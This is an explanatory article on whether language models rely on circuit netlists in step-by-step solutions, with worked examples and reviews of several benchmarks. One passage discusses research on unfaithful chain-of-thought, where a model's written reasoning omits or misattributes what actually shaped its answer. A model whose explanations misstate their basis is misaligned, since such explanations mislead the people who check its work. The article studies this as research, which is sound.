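# Do language models use the netlist when they solve circuit problems step by step?

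## What a netlist says, and what it means to use one

A netlist is a text description of an electric circuit, with one line per component. Each line gives the component's name, the points in the circuit where its terminals attach, and often a value such as a resistance. Engineers write netlists mostly as input for circuit simulators, which are programs that compute a circuit's voltages and currents. The common format comes from SPICE, a simulator developed at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, and SPICE's descendants still use much the same format.

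Because a netlist is plain text, it also fits easily into a prompt for a language model. Skelic, Xu and colleagues (2025) added netlists to *CIRCUIT*, a benchmark of 510 circuit questions, after models in early trials had trouble with the diagrams, especially the orientation of components. Of its 102 question templates, 79 include a netlist. But when the team read the answers of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, they noticed that sometimes, "even when given a netlist, GPT's response would not indicate its use".

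That remark could describe several cases. The model may have been unable to read the netlist, or it may have been able to read it but relied on the diagram instead. It may also have relied on the netlist without mentioning it, which would not be a failure. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how a netlist encodes a circuit, and a complete worked example helps.

### Reading a line

The documentation of GNU, the free-software project, gives a simple example. The line `R29 6 8 22k` describes a 22-kilohm resistor between nodes 6 and 8, where a node is a point at which component terminals meet. The first letter of the name gives the component type (R for a resistor, V for a voltage source, I for a current source and C for a capacitor). The nodes come next, then the value. In the CIRCUIT netlists the value is optional, because the question often supplies it ("assume that R1 = 2 Ohm").

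The order of the nodes doesn't matter for a resistor, but it does for many other components. *Ngspice User's Manual* (Vogt, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026), which documents the widely used simulator ngspice, gives the standard syntax for a voltage source, with the positive node first. Skelic and colleagues keep that convention and explain it in the prompt. For a current source, they first list the node the current comes from. They list the four terminals of a MOS transistor in the order drain, gate, source, body, and swapping two of them usually describes a different circuit.

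The name 0 is reserved for ground, the reference point whose voltage counts as zero. "The voltage at N2" means the voltage difference between N2 and ground. All other node names are arbitrary, so replacing N2 with an unused name on every line where it occurs would not change the circuit.

No single line in a netlist records a connection between two components. If one line reads `R1 N1 N2` and another reads `R2 N2 N3`, then R1 and R2 are connected, but only because N2 appears in both lines. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *NetlistBench* that a reader has to rebuild the topology (which components connect to which) from the whole list. Finding which nodes R2 connects to requires only one line, but finding what else connects to N2 requires reading all of them, and they can come in almost any order.

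This makes a netlist compact but rather fragile. One wrong character in a node name connects a component to a different node. Simulators catch some of these errors. For example, ngspice requires at least two connections at nearly every node, and a mistyped name tends to leave a node with only one. But simulators can't catch a voltage source whose two nodes are in the wrong order, because the result is a different but valid circuit.

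### Series, parallel and Ohm's law

Two components are in series when they share a node that no other component connects to, so the current leaving one must enter the other. They are in parallel when they share both nodes, so the voltage across each is the same. A reader can identify either arrangement by comparing node names in the netlist, without a drawing.

By Ohm's law, the voltage across a resistor equals the current through it times its resistance, V = IR. It follows that resistances in series add, and that two resistors in parallel act as a single resistor whose resistance is the product of their resistances divided by the sum.

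The worked example that Skelic and colleagues include in some of their prompts uses only these rules. In its netlist, a current source drives 2 amperes from ground into N1. R1 and R2 (500 ohms each) each connect N1 to N2. R3 (300 ohms) and R4 (100 ohms) each connect N2 to N3, and R5 (100 ohms) connects N3 to ground.

R1 and R2 share N1 and N2, so they are in parallel and act as one resistor of 250 ohms. R3 and R4 share N2 and N3, so they are also in parallel and act as one resistor of 75 ohms. After these two replacements, only two resistors meet at N2, so they are in series. R5 is in series with them for the same reason at N3. The total is 250 + 75 + 100 = 425 ohms, and a current of 2 amperes through it produces 850 volts.

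### Problem 46, worked in full

Most circuits of any interest do not fold up so neatly. Problem 46 of the benchmark, which Skelic and colleagues adapted from an introductory MIT course, asks for the power delivered to R3 in this circuit, here with the sources listed first:

```
V1 0 N1
V2 N2 N4
V3 N3 0
R1 N1 N2
R2 N2 N3
R3 N4 0
```

The question gives V1 = 80 V, V2 = 100 V, V3 = 40 V, R1 = 2 ohms, R2 = 12 ohms and R3 = 4 ohms. Sorting the twelve terminals by node rebuilds the topology.

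| Node | Terminals that meet there |
|---|---|
| 0 (ground) | V1 (+), V3 (−), R3 |
| N1 | V1 (−), R1 |
| N2 | R1, R2, V2 (+) |
| N3 | R2, V3 (+) |
| N4 | V2 (−), R3 |

Only two terminals meet at N1, so V1 and R1 are in series. The same goes for R2 and V3 at N3, and for V2 and R3 at N4. R1 and R2 share N2 but are not in series, because V2 also connects to that node. The circuit therefore has three branches from N2 to ground, each with one source and one resistor. Adding up resistances is not enough to solve it, because every branch contains a source.

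The next step uses two further laws, which the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff described in 1845. Kirchhoff's current law holds that the currents leaving a node add up to zero, counting a current that arrives as negative. His voltage law holds that the voltage differences around any closed loop add up to zero. This means each node has a single voltage, whichever route one uses to calculate it, so one can treat the node voltages as the unknowns.

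The voltage sources eliminate most of the unknown node voltages. V1 is an 80 V source with its positive terminal at ground and its negative terminal at N1, so N1 is at −80 V. V3 has its positive terminal at N3 and its negative terminal at ground, so N3 is at +40 V. V2 holds N2 100 volts above N4, so N4 = N2 − 100 and only one unknown remains.

The current law at N2 alone would not quite do, because Ohm's law does not apply to a voltage source and the current through V2 is unknown. The usual remedy is to draw an imaginary boundary around N2 and N4 together. V2 then lies wholly inside it, and the only currents that cross the boundary are those through the three resistors:

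(N2 + 80)/2 + (N2 − 40)/12 + N4/4 = 0

Putting N2 − 100 in place of N4 and multiplying by 12 gives

6(N2 + 80) + (N2 − 40) + 3(N2 − 100) = 0

which comes to 10 × N2 + 140 = 0. So N2 = −14 V and N4 = −114 V. The power in a resistor is the square of the voltage across it divided by its resistance, and for R3 that is 114²/4 = 3,249 watts.

The currents and power both balance, which supports the result. The currents are 33 amperes through R1, 4.5 through R2 and 28.5 through R3, and 4.5 + 28.5 = 33. The three resistors dissipate 2,178, 243 and 3,249 watts, for a total of 5,670 watts. The three sources deliver the same total, from 2,640, 2,850 and 180 watts.

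Much of this depends on small details of the netlist. In the table below, one change reverses V1 and the other removes V2. The remaining components keep their values.

| Circuit | Voltage at N2 | Power in R3 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the netlist | −14 V | 3,249 W |
| V1 the other way round (`V1 N1 0`) | 82 V | 81 W |
| V2 missing, R3 straight from N2 to ground | −44 V | 484 W |
| Both changes | 52 V | 676 W |

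Swapping two node names on one line divides the answer by forty. When given this netlist, GPT-4o treated N1 as being at +80 V.

### Reading, use, correct use and mention

With the example in hand, four things come apart that the phrase "the model used the netlist" runs together.

A solver that can *read* the netlist above can list which components are connected to N2, or say whether R1 and R2 are in series. Asking such questions directly tests this ability. A solver that passes may still not use the netlist when asked to find the power in R3, much as a person who can read a map may drive home from memory.

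A solver uses the netlist if changing the connections in it, while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, changes the solution. A language model can produce different text from the same prompt on different runs, so one changed answer is weak evidence of use. The change has to be larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

By this definition, a solver who takes only the component names from the netlist and guesses how they are connected has not used it. The definition also covers the solution, not just the final number. Suppose V1 and R1 swapped places in their branch, with the source's polarity unchanged. The voltage at N1 would change, and a solver working from the netlist would write a different equation for it. But the power in R3 would stay at 3,249 watts, because the order of two components in series doesn't affect the current, so checking only the final answer would not reveal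 the different equation.

*Correct use* also requires the equations in the solution to match the connections in the netlist. Suppose a solver wrongly believes that a source's negative terminal is listed first. It will read `V1 0 N1` as putting N1 at +80 V and `V1 N1 0` as putting N1 at −80 V. Both answers are wrong, but both depend on the netlist, so a wrong equation is poor evidence that a model ignored the netlist. If the prompt also included a diagram, a right answer is equally poor evidence that the model used the netlist, because the model could have relied on the diagram.

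Whether a solution *mentions* the netlist depends only on the solution's text. It does if it refers to the netlist or contains names found only there. In problem 46, the name R3 isn't evidence of a mention, because it also appears in the question. A phrase like "the voltage at N4" is better evidence, at least when the diagram doesn't label its nodes, as with some diagrams in the CIRCUIT benchmark.

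Mention and use can occur in any combination:

| | The netlist affects the solution | The netlist does not affect the solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Mention** | The solution cites `V1 0 N1` and puts N1 at −80 V; with the nodes exchanged it has +80 V. | The solution opens with "From the netlist", then treats a familiar circuit without V2 and arrives at 676 W whatever the lines contain. |
| **No mention** | The solution starts from "a 100 V source in series with R3", and this sentence changes whenever the line for V2 does. | The solution takes the circuit from the diagram, and stays the same under any change to the netlist. |

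Researchers who study how models explain themselves have encountered both mixed cases, though with hints in place of netlists. In a common experiment, the prompt contains a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how such a hint shifts the answers even when the model's reasoning never mentions it, which is use without mention. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, warn that a model may mention the hint only in a final check, after reasoning that the hint did not influence. A search for the relevant words would then count a mention where there was no use.

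The same two authors, following earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg, define a faithful explanation as one that matches the reasoning that actually produced the answer. Here the explanation is the chain of thought, the step-by-step solution a model writes before its answer. A solution is unfaithful if it attributes equations to the netlist that the model got from somewhere else. Researchers disagree about whether a solution that doesn't mention a netlist that affected the answer is also unfaithful or merely incomplete.

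### What else a solver can go by

A solver that does not use the netlist can usually get the circuit from several other sources, most obviously the diagram. In the CIRCUIT experiments, every model that received a netlist also received the diagram, if the question had one, and the prompt introduced the netlist as an aid "to better understand the given circuit diagram". The worked example in the prompt also puts the diagram first. Its solution finds the series and parallel connections in the figure, and only then adds "We confirm this in the netlist". A model that imitates this example could well write that sentence without checking the netlist.

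The question's wording also names the components, gives their values, and sometimes explicitly describes part of the arrangement. The component numbering can help too, although it should not. In the example with five resistors above, R1 is paired with R2 and R3 with R4, and R5 comes last, so a solver who paired resistors in numerical order would reach 850 volts without looking at the node names.

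Common textbook circuits also appear many times in a language model's training data. *Example Circuits and Netlists*, from the online open-textbook library LibreTexts, includes one with two voltage sources and three resistors. Each source connects to a shared node through its own resistor, and the third resistor connects that node to ground. Apart from the values, this is problem 46 with V1 reversed and no source in the middle branch. A solver that mistook problem 46 for the textbook circuit would get 676 watts, the figure in the last row of the earlier table. The working would look competent, and every equation in it would be correct for the textbook circuit.

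Ignoring a netlist is not necessarily a mistake. The simplest question in the CIRCUIT paper is to find the current in a circuit with one 5-volt source and one 100-ohm resistor. These can form a closed circuit in only one way, so the answer is 0.05 amperes and the two-line netlist that comes with the question adds nothing. A netlist also adds nothing for a larger circuit if the solver can read the diagram reliably. An engineer with a clear drawing would probably not use the netlist either.

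Some measurements are consistent with this account. In *SPARC*, Sadia, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on circuit diagrams with and without the matching netlist. On textbook-style questions, the netlist made little difference, and three of the five models did slightly worse with it. On a second set of questions, generated from simulations of netlists, adding the netlist raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points for three of the five. Redundancy is a plausible reason for the first result, but accuracy alone cannot confirm it, because the scores might have been the same if the netlist had interfered with the models' reasoning.

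Not using the netlist becomes a fault when it holds something the solver needs and cannot get elsewhere. Without a figure, the text of problem 46 gives three sources, three resistors and their values. That description fits both the problem's circuit, in which R3 absorbs 3,249 watts, and the same circuit with V1 reversed, in which R3 absorbs 81 watts. Only the order of the two nodes on V1's line in the netlist distinguishes them.

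## Tests of whether models can read a netlist

A model can act on that detail only if it can read V1's line. The direct way to test this is to ask about the netlist itself, without a physics problem. Ma and colleagues did this with NetlistBench, published in August 2026. It has 2,342 cases in 24 families. The model answers factual questions about a netlist in eight families (800 cases) and edits a netlist in the other sixteen, for instance by adding a component or renaming a node wherever it occurs.

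The netlists come from two existing collections of analog circuits, mostly transistor circuits. In the larger collection, the simpler circuits typically have five components and the largest has 69, which means many are much larger than textbook circuits. A program writes each question from a template and works out the answer from the netlist, so no human or model has to judge the replies.

The scoring program parses the edited netlist and the reference into lists of components, with their terminals, nodes and values, and compares the lists. A plain text comparison would be too strict about harmless differences, such as 1000 in place of 1k, and too lenient about a single wrong character in a node name, which can rewire the circuit. The program ignores differences that leave the circuit unchanged, such as the order of a resistor's two nodes, but fails any output that lacks a component or renames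 a node the instruction did not mention. On the factual questions, a reply has to match the computed answer in full. A list of eight terminals with one missing scores zero, so some of the low scores below may include answers that were nearly right.

### Copying and connecting

Three lines are enough to show why some of these questions are much harder than others.

```
V1 N1 0
R1 N2 N1
R2 0 N2
```

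A model can answer the question "Which nodes does R1 connect to, in order?" by copying N2 and N1 from the second line of the netlist, without knowing what a node is.

A reader asked which terminals meet at N2 has to combine the second and third lines and check the first to rule out V1. Asking for the neighbours of R1's first terminal adds a step, because the reader must first see that this terminal is at N2, then search the other lines for N2 and report the second terminal of R2.

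Judging whether two netlists describe the same circuit requires the whole set of connections at once. Here is a second netlist to compare with the first:

```
R1 a 0
V1 b 0
R2 b a
```

This netlist describes the same circuit as the one above, although the two have no line in common. Renaming a to N2 and b to N1 and swapping the resistors' names makes the connections identical. Changing the last character from a to 0 would make the circuits different, because R2 would then be directly across the source and R1 would be connected only at one end, to ground.

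NetlistBench has 100 cases of each of these four tasks. Ma and colleagues tested six models on them with reasoning off, and tested one of the six again with reasoning on. The table shows the percentage of correct replies.

| Model | A component's nodes, in order | Everything attached to a node | A terminal's neighbours | Same circuit or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98 | 97 | 90 |
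| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 42 | 13 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 59 | 20 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 53 | 12 | 49 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 99 | 21 | 4 | 55 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 | 15 | 2 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 100 | 96 | 93 | 97 |

All the models can copy, but they differ in how well they recover connections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does this almost as well as it copies, whereas GPT-4.1 copied without error but found a terminal's neighbours in only 13 of 100 cases. Misunderstood instructions are unlikely to have caused the errors, since the replies usually had the required format but got facts about the circuit wrong.

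The last column scores yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would average 50%. With 100 cases, scores of 49, 55 and 56 are within the range that guessing would produce, and GPT-4.1's 67 is better than guessing but still not good. Ma and colleagues do not report what share of the pairs match, so a model that always gave the same answer could score somewhat above or below 50.

Another set of questions, which falls between copying and connecting, asks for nodes by the role of the terminal, such as a transistor's gate, rather than by position as in the copying task. The answer is still on a single line, but the model also has to know which position has which role. Scores ranged from 6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-4.1 at 73%. A similar difficulty could explain GPT-4o's sign error at N1 in problem 46, since a model can copy V1's line perfectly without knowing which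 node is positive.

### What reasoning changes

With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (bottom row of the table) went from 12% to 93% on neighbours, from 53% to 96% on the terminals attached to a node, and from 49% to 97% on equivalence. This is probably because a chain of thought lets the model go through the lines and sort the terminals by node, much as the table for problem 46 did, before it answers.

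If that is right, an ordinary request to work step by step should also help, and it did. On a sample of 718 cases, such a prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 52% to 75% overall, and the built-in reasoning mode raised it to 81%. Qwen3.6-Flash rose from 45% to 78% with the prompt and 85% with reasoning. On neighbours, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 7% to 47% with the prompt and 100% with reasoning, though there were only 30 cases. This matters for the CIRCUIT benchmark because GPT-4o wrote out its solutions there, and scores for direct answers probably understate how well a model can read a netlist when it works step by step.

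Reasoning helped much less with long chains of edits. When a single instruction contained fifteen edits that depended on one another, reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 0% to 31%, still below the 34% that GPT-4.1 achieved without reasoning. Small error rates are enough to produce such results. If errors are independent, a model that gets 92.5% of its edits right will complete fifteen in a row only about 31% of the time. But some single edits are hard too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly added one component in 41% of cases without reasoning and 55% with it.

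Solving a circuit by hand involves the same kind of chain. In the five-resistor example, replacing R1 and R2 with a single resistor produces a new circuit, and the next step has to start from that circuit. The solver doesn't have to write a new netlist each time, which probably makes the task easier, but an early mistake carries into later steps in the same way.

Ma and colleagues also tried replacing SPICE with PySpice, a library for writing circuits in Python, which models have seen a great deal of. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 52% to 58% overall and left Qwen3.6-Flash at 45%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 50% to 80% at adding a component, but both models dropped from about a third to 10% on three-step edits to subcircuits, the reusable blocks inside a larger netlist. Scores on neighbours barely changed, which is unsurprising because PySpice also expresses a connection by repeating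 a node name, so the reader has the same sorting to do.

### Circuits of textbook size

The circuits in NetlistBench are unlike most homework problems, so its scores may not carry over to a six-line netlist. *AITEE* (Knievel, Bernhardt and Bernhardt, 2025) used circuits closer to those in CIRCUIT. AITEE is a tutoring system for first-semester electrical engineering students, and its designers wanted to know whether a language model could understand the circuits that students would ask about. They wrote 24 netlists of sources and resistors, three for each of eight circuit types, and a correct description of each. They then asked four models to describe the circuits from the netlists alone.

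GPT-4 graded each description from 0 to 4 by comparing it with the correct one. The table shows each model's points as a share of the maximum.

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Step by step, with four examples | The same, with node information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
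| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

With the plain prompt, the model had to describe the circuit briefly. With the step-by-step prompt, it had to explain how the components connect, then how current flows from one pole of the source to the other, then which parts are in series or parallel, before describing the whole circuit. Changing only the prompt nearly doubled the middle-sized Llama model's score but barely improved the smallest one's, which suggests that step-by-step prompting helps only a model that can carry out the steps.

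Knievel and colleagues found that the models typically struggled to interpret nodes. With the plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described simple series and parallel circuits accurately but had trouble with nodes and parallel branches in more complex ones. For the tests in the last column, a program therefore worked out information about the nodes in advance, and the prompt included this information and some guidance on reading a netlist.

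The node information helped surprisingly little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 0.02, or about two of the 96 points available across the 24 netlists. Three of the models were already close to the maximum and had little room to improve, but the smallest model had plenty and gained only 0.07. Knievel and colleagues did not try the node information with the plain prompt, where it might have made more difference.

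These scores are less reliable than NetlistBench's. The judge was a language model, and it took off points for small departures from the reference description. A model may also be able to describe some netlists correctly without working out the connections. The netlist in the sample prompt is a single loop of a source and four resistors, named R_A to R_D. The letters and node numbers both run in order around the loop, so a model could describe it correctly by listing the resistors alphabetically.

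### Recognising a circuit

In *GENIE-ASI*, Pham, Venkitaraman and colleagues (2025) guarded against hints of this sort by replacing internal node names like "out1FirstStage" with single letters. They asked models to find standard building blocks, such as current mirrors, in 300 amplifier netlists. Their stricter score runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for a block only if the model names its type and lists exactly the right components. When reading the netlists directly, GPT-4.1 scored 0.49 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 0.64.

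GPT-4.1 scored higher when a program searched the netlists for it. It scored 0.58 when it followed instructions it had derived from six labelled examples, and 0.70 when it turned those instructions into a Python program that did the search. DeepSeek R1's score fell from 0.63 with instructions to 0.48 with a program, so the method depends on the quality of the code the model writes.

*NEMESIS2.0* (Ghosh, Harjani and Sapatnekar, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5, set to high reasoning effort, the netlists of seven amplifiers and comparators, ten times each. From the netlist alone, the model identified the type of circuit in 20% to 80% of runs, depending on the circuit. With the schematic drawing added, it was right every time.

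Much of the difficulty may have been in naming the circuit. For an amplifier with only five transistors, GPT-5.5 named the type correctly in 30% of runs but interpreted 93.8% of the nets (nodes) correctly. An engineer would also find the type easier to recognise from a drawing. But for one of the seven circuits, the model interpreted only 47.5% of the nets correctly. Misread connections could be part of the reason, since the score covers both the connections and the purpose of each net. Ghosh and colleagues did not test the drawing alone, so the perfect scores don't show whether the netlist still helped once the model had the drawing.

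Netlist size also limits models. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, asked three late-2026 models to turn whole digital netlists, from 43 logic gates to several thousand, into compact code. Only 7 of 152 replies succeeded, though this task demands much more than finding connections.

### From reading to using

A failure to read the netlist could plausibly explain what Skelic and colleagues noticed in GPT-4o's answers. None of these studies tested how well GPT-4o reads netlists, but GPT-4.1, released about a year later, often failed to recover connections when it answered directly. On the other hand, problem 46 has only six lines, and GPT-4o had room to work through them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the same year as GPT-4o, described most small circuits well under similar conditions.

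This explanation is weaker for reasoning models. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered more than 90% of the questions about connections, on circuits that were often much larger than those in homework problems. If such a model writes equations that do not fit a six-line netlist, it is more likely to have taken the circuit from somewhere else or made a mistake later in the solution than to have misread the netlist.

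A high reading score also does not show that a model uses the netlist without being asked to. NetlistBench questions are about the netlist, and the prompt contains no other source for the answer. CIRCUIT questions ask for a voltage or a power, and usually come with a diagram.

To separate reading from use, one could ask the same model, in separate conversations, to list a circuit's connections and to write its equations. If the model correctly listed what meets at N2 but wrote equations for a different circuit, that would be strong evidence against inability to read as the explanation. Knievel and colleagues came close to this design by having four models both describe circuits and solve problems about them. For the problems, however, the researchers supplied a correct description of each circuit, which removed reading from the task. Even so, with a plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned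 only 69% of the available points, and the Llama models earned between 15% and 50%.

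## Accuracy with and without the netlist

If a model uses the netlist when it solves a problem, adding one to the prompt should turn some wrong answers into right ones. Researchers can test this by comparing scores on the same questions with and without the netlists. CIRCUIT and SPARC both include this comparison, and in both, some models scored higher with the netlist and others scored lower.

### Seven questions out of 395

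Each CIRCUIT template comes with five sets of component values, so the 79 templates with netlists account for 395 of the 510 questions. Skelic and colleagues gave these to three models available in 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered under four prompts, all of which included the diagram. The prompts added the netlist, a worked example (the five-resistor circuit), both, or neither. A program extracted the final number and marked it right if it was within 0.001 of the correct value.

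| Model | Worked example | Without netlist | With netlist | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 40.8% | 42.5% | +7 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 31.4% | 37.2% | +23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | 31.7% | 31.4% | −1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 32.4% | 30.9% | −6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 30.6% | 28.6% | −8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 24.8% | 26.1% | +5 |

In the first row, GPT-4o answered 168 questions correctly with netlists and 161 without. Those seven additional correct answers raised its accuracy on all 510 questions from 46.7% to 48.0%, the best overall result in the paper.

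Seven is also a net figure, and the published totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction. Seven answers may have gone from wrong to right with none going the other way, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. Or 47 may have improved and 40 got worse, in which case a second run of the same prompt could easily have produced a difference that large.

The remaining 115 questions have no netlists, so they provide an accidental check on how much scores change for other reasons. The models answered them with both versions of the worked example, one with a netlist and one without, but had the same information about the circuit in question each time. GPT-4o got five fewer right with the netlist version (63.5% instead of 67.8%), Gemini 1.5 Pro got four fewer, and GPT-4 Turbo got one more. A drop like GPT-4o's would be about 17 questions out of 395, so a change of seven is unremarkable.

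The comparison is weaker still because the five variants of each template share a circuit, a diagram and a netlist, so a model that misreads the circuit will tend to get all five wrong. Without the netlist or the example, GPT-4o got all five right for 17 templates. If the variants were independent, a model with its accuracy would do that for about one template in 79. A net gain of seven questions could therefore come from as few as two circuits.

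If two runs score about p on n independent questions, chance alone typically separates them by √(2p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of the difference. With p = 0.42, this is 3.5 percentage points for n = 395 and 7.9 points for n = 79. GPT-4o's gain was only 1.7 points, though both figures are probably too high because the formula assumes that the two runs used different questions.

The gain of 23 questions is better evidence of a real effect, but its cause is hard to identify. The worked example alone had cut GPT-4o's score from 40.8% to 31.4%, and the version with netlists recovered only part of the loss. Besides the netlists, that version had the extra netlist check in its worked solution and an explanation in the prompt of how to read each type of component.

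The netlists contain comments as well as connections. Skelic and colleagues added these comments to some lines to show where a current or voltage is measured and in which direction. In the problem with one source and one resistor, for example, the line `R N1 0; I` means that I is the current through R from N1 to ground. A model could get the sign of an answer right from such a comment without working out how the circuit is connected.

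The scoring is also imprecise. The margin of 0.001 is the same for every answer, so it is stricter for large answers than for small ones. GPT-4o was marked wrong on one question because it rounded 1.1 to 1.099, whereas an answer of 0.0005 amperes would pass if the correct value were 0.001. Two of the researchers also graded GPT-4o's solutions by hand and accepted only those without errors. This lowered its score with netlists and no example from 42.5% to 36.5%. They did not grade its solutions to the same questions without netlists, so it is unclear whether the netlist improved the reasoning.

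### Textbook questions and simulated ones

In June 2026, Sadia and colleagues published a larger comparison. Five models answered each question with the diagram alone, with the diagram and the netlist, and with the netlist alone, and were prompted to reason step by step. CktBench has 1,205 textbook-style questions, and NetQ has 495 questions generated from netlists. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

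| Model | CktBench: diagram | CktBench: both | CktBench: netlist | NetQ: diagram | NetQ: both | NetQ: netlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.7 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 39.1 | 54.8 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40.2 | 43.2 | 35.1 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5V | 31.7 | 28.6 | 26.4 | 29.5 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41.7 | 40.4 | 36.6 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 22.0 |

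On CktBench, adding the netlist to the diagram raised the two GPT models' scores by 1.6 and 2.9 points and lowered the other three models' scores by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The standard error for 1,205 questions is about two points, so only Claude Sonnet 4's loss is clearly larger than chance would usually produce.

The CktBench questions come from an existing collection of electrical engineering problems, some of them multiple-choice. The problems had diagrams but no netlists, so GPT-5 drafted netlists from the diagrams, and the researchers checked and corrected them. The drafts had reversed diodes, voltmeters listed as voltage sources, and crossing wires assigned to the wrong nodes. Any such errors that remained would have misled a model that relied on the netlist and lowered its score.

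NetQ, by contrast, takes its circuits from a collection that already pairs diagrams with netlists. A language model made small changes to a netlist, ran it through a simulator, and wrote a question about the results, so the answer came directly from the simulation. On NetQ, adding the netlist raised GPT-5.1's score by 11.3 points and those of Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.5V by almost 16 each. These gains are too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

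The netlist clearly helped these three models, but the connections it lists may not be the reason. In an example that Sadia and colleagues wrote for the question-writing model, the netlist includes the supply voltage and the transistor's dimensions and electrical parameters, and the question asks for the voltages "at nodes 1 and 2". If a diagram lacks these numbers and labels, a model with only the diagram cannot answer, however well it reads the drawing. A model that took the supply voltage from the netlist and the connections from the diagram would also have been more accurate with the netlist than without it.

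The netlist did not help GPT-4o or Qwen3-VL on NetQ, but this is weak evidence that they failed to use it. Both often returned placeholder text instead of an answer, so their low scores may have little to do with how well they solve circuit problems.

The scoring was also loose. A numerical answer counted as right if it was within 0.5 of the correct value. If that margin is absolute, it matters little for an answer of 850 volts. But one of the currents in the demonstration is −0.78 milliamperes, and if the answer is recorded in amperes, anything from about −0.5 to 0.5 would pass, including zero. On questions like this, the scoring cannot distinguish a model that analysed the circuit from one that guessed.

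Another result comes close to showing that GPT-5.1 relies on the netlist. Sadia and colleagues gave it the diagram and a netlist that a vision model had extracted from the diagram, with the extraction errors left in. On NetQ, GPT-5.1 scored 30.5% with this netlist, 52.5% with the correct one and 41.2% with none. A model that ignored the netlist should have stayed near 41%. On CktBench, the extracted netlist made hardly any difference (44.1%, against 44.7% with the diagram alone).

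The NetQ result still leaves some doubt about what GPT-5.1 used the netlist for. Node numbers are arbitrary, so node 2 in an extracted netlist may not be node 2 in the question. A model that used the netlist only to identify the point in the question would have made the same kind of error.

### Redundant, unreadable or ignored

If adding the netlist to a prompt that already contains the diagram changes accuracy only slightly, the model may have read both and found the same circuit in each, been unable to read the netlist, or ignored it. Any of these could explain the CIRCUIT results.

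GPT-5.1 did about equally well on CktBench with the diagram, with the netlist and with both. The scores would look like this if the two descriptions contained the same information and GPT-5.1 could read either, if it answered many of the questions from their wording, or if most of its errors came after it had worked out the circuit. The last explanation has some support, because GPT-5.1 reached 78.2% from the netlist and the question alone when a simulator did the calculations. The netlists therefore contained enough information to answer far more questions than it answered correctly without the simulator.

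The explanation that the netlist only repeats what is in the diagram fits Claude Sonnet 4 less well. In a separate test, the model scored 47.5 out of 100 at identifying the components in the CktBench diagrams, on a measure that penalises both missed and invented components. Some of those errors may only be differences in naming. Still, a model that reads diagrams this poorly should have found a good deal in the netlist that it had missed in the drawing, yet its accuracy fell when it was given the netlist.

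The netlist-only scores suggest why accuracy fell when the netlist was added. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.7% with the diagram alone, 46.1% with the netlist alone and 47.1% with both. Its score with both was close to its netlist-only score, whereas a model that ignored the netlist would have stayed near 51.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 may have switched from the diagram, which it handled better, to the netlist. GLM-4.5V's scores follow a similar but weaker pattern. Because a drop in accuracy can be a sign that a model used the netlist, the losses in either benchmark are not evidence that the models ignored it.

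There is a serious possibility that the older models in CIRCUIT could not read the netlist. GPT-4.1 could rarely list a terminal's neighbours when Ma and colleagues asked it to answer directly, and there is no reason to expect that GPT-4 Turbo would have done better. CIRCUIT has no prompt that gives the netlist without the diagram, so it does not show how far each model could get from the netlist alone.

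### A design that could tell them apart

Asking the same questions with five different prompts would distinguish between the three explanations. The table shows the accuracy each explanation predicts, assuming that the model can read the diagrams and that the questions can't be answered without the circuit.

| Prompt | Netlist redundant | Netlist unreadable | Netlist ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Low | Low | Low |
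| Question and diagram | High | High | High |
| Question and netlist | High | Low | High |
| Question, diagram and netlist | High | High | High |
| Question, diagram and a wrong netlist | Lower | High | High |

CIRCUIT compared prompts that had only the diagram to prompts that had both the diagram and the netlist. The three columns are identical for those two prompts, so CIRCUIT's results cannot be used to choose between the columns. SPARC also tested the netlist alone and, for one model, an extracted netlist that was sometimes wrong.

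Neither study reports scores for the question on its own, so it is unclear how many of the right answers needed a circuit description. A model can guess on a multiple-choice question, or recognise a standard problem from its wording and component values. If the question alone produced 40% on CktBench, the similar scores with the diagram and with the netlist would mean very little.

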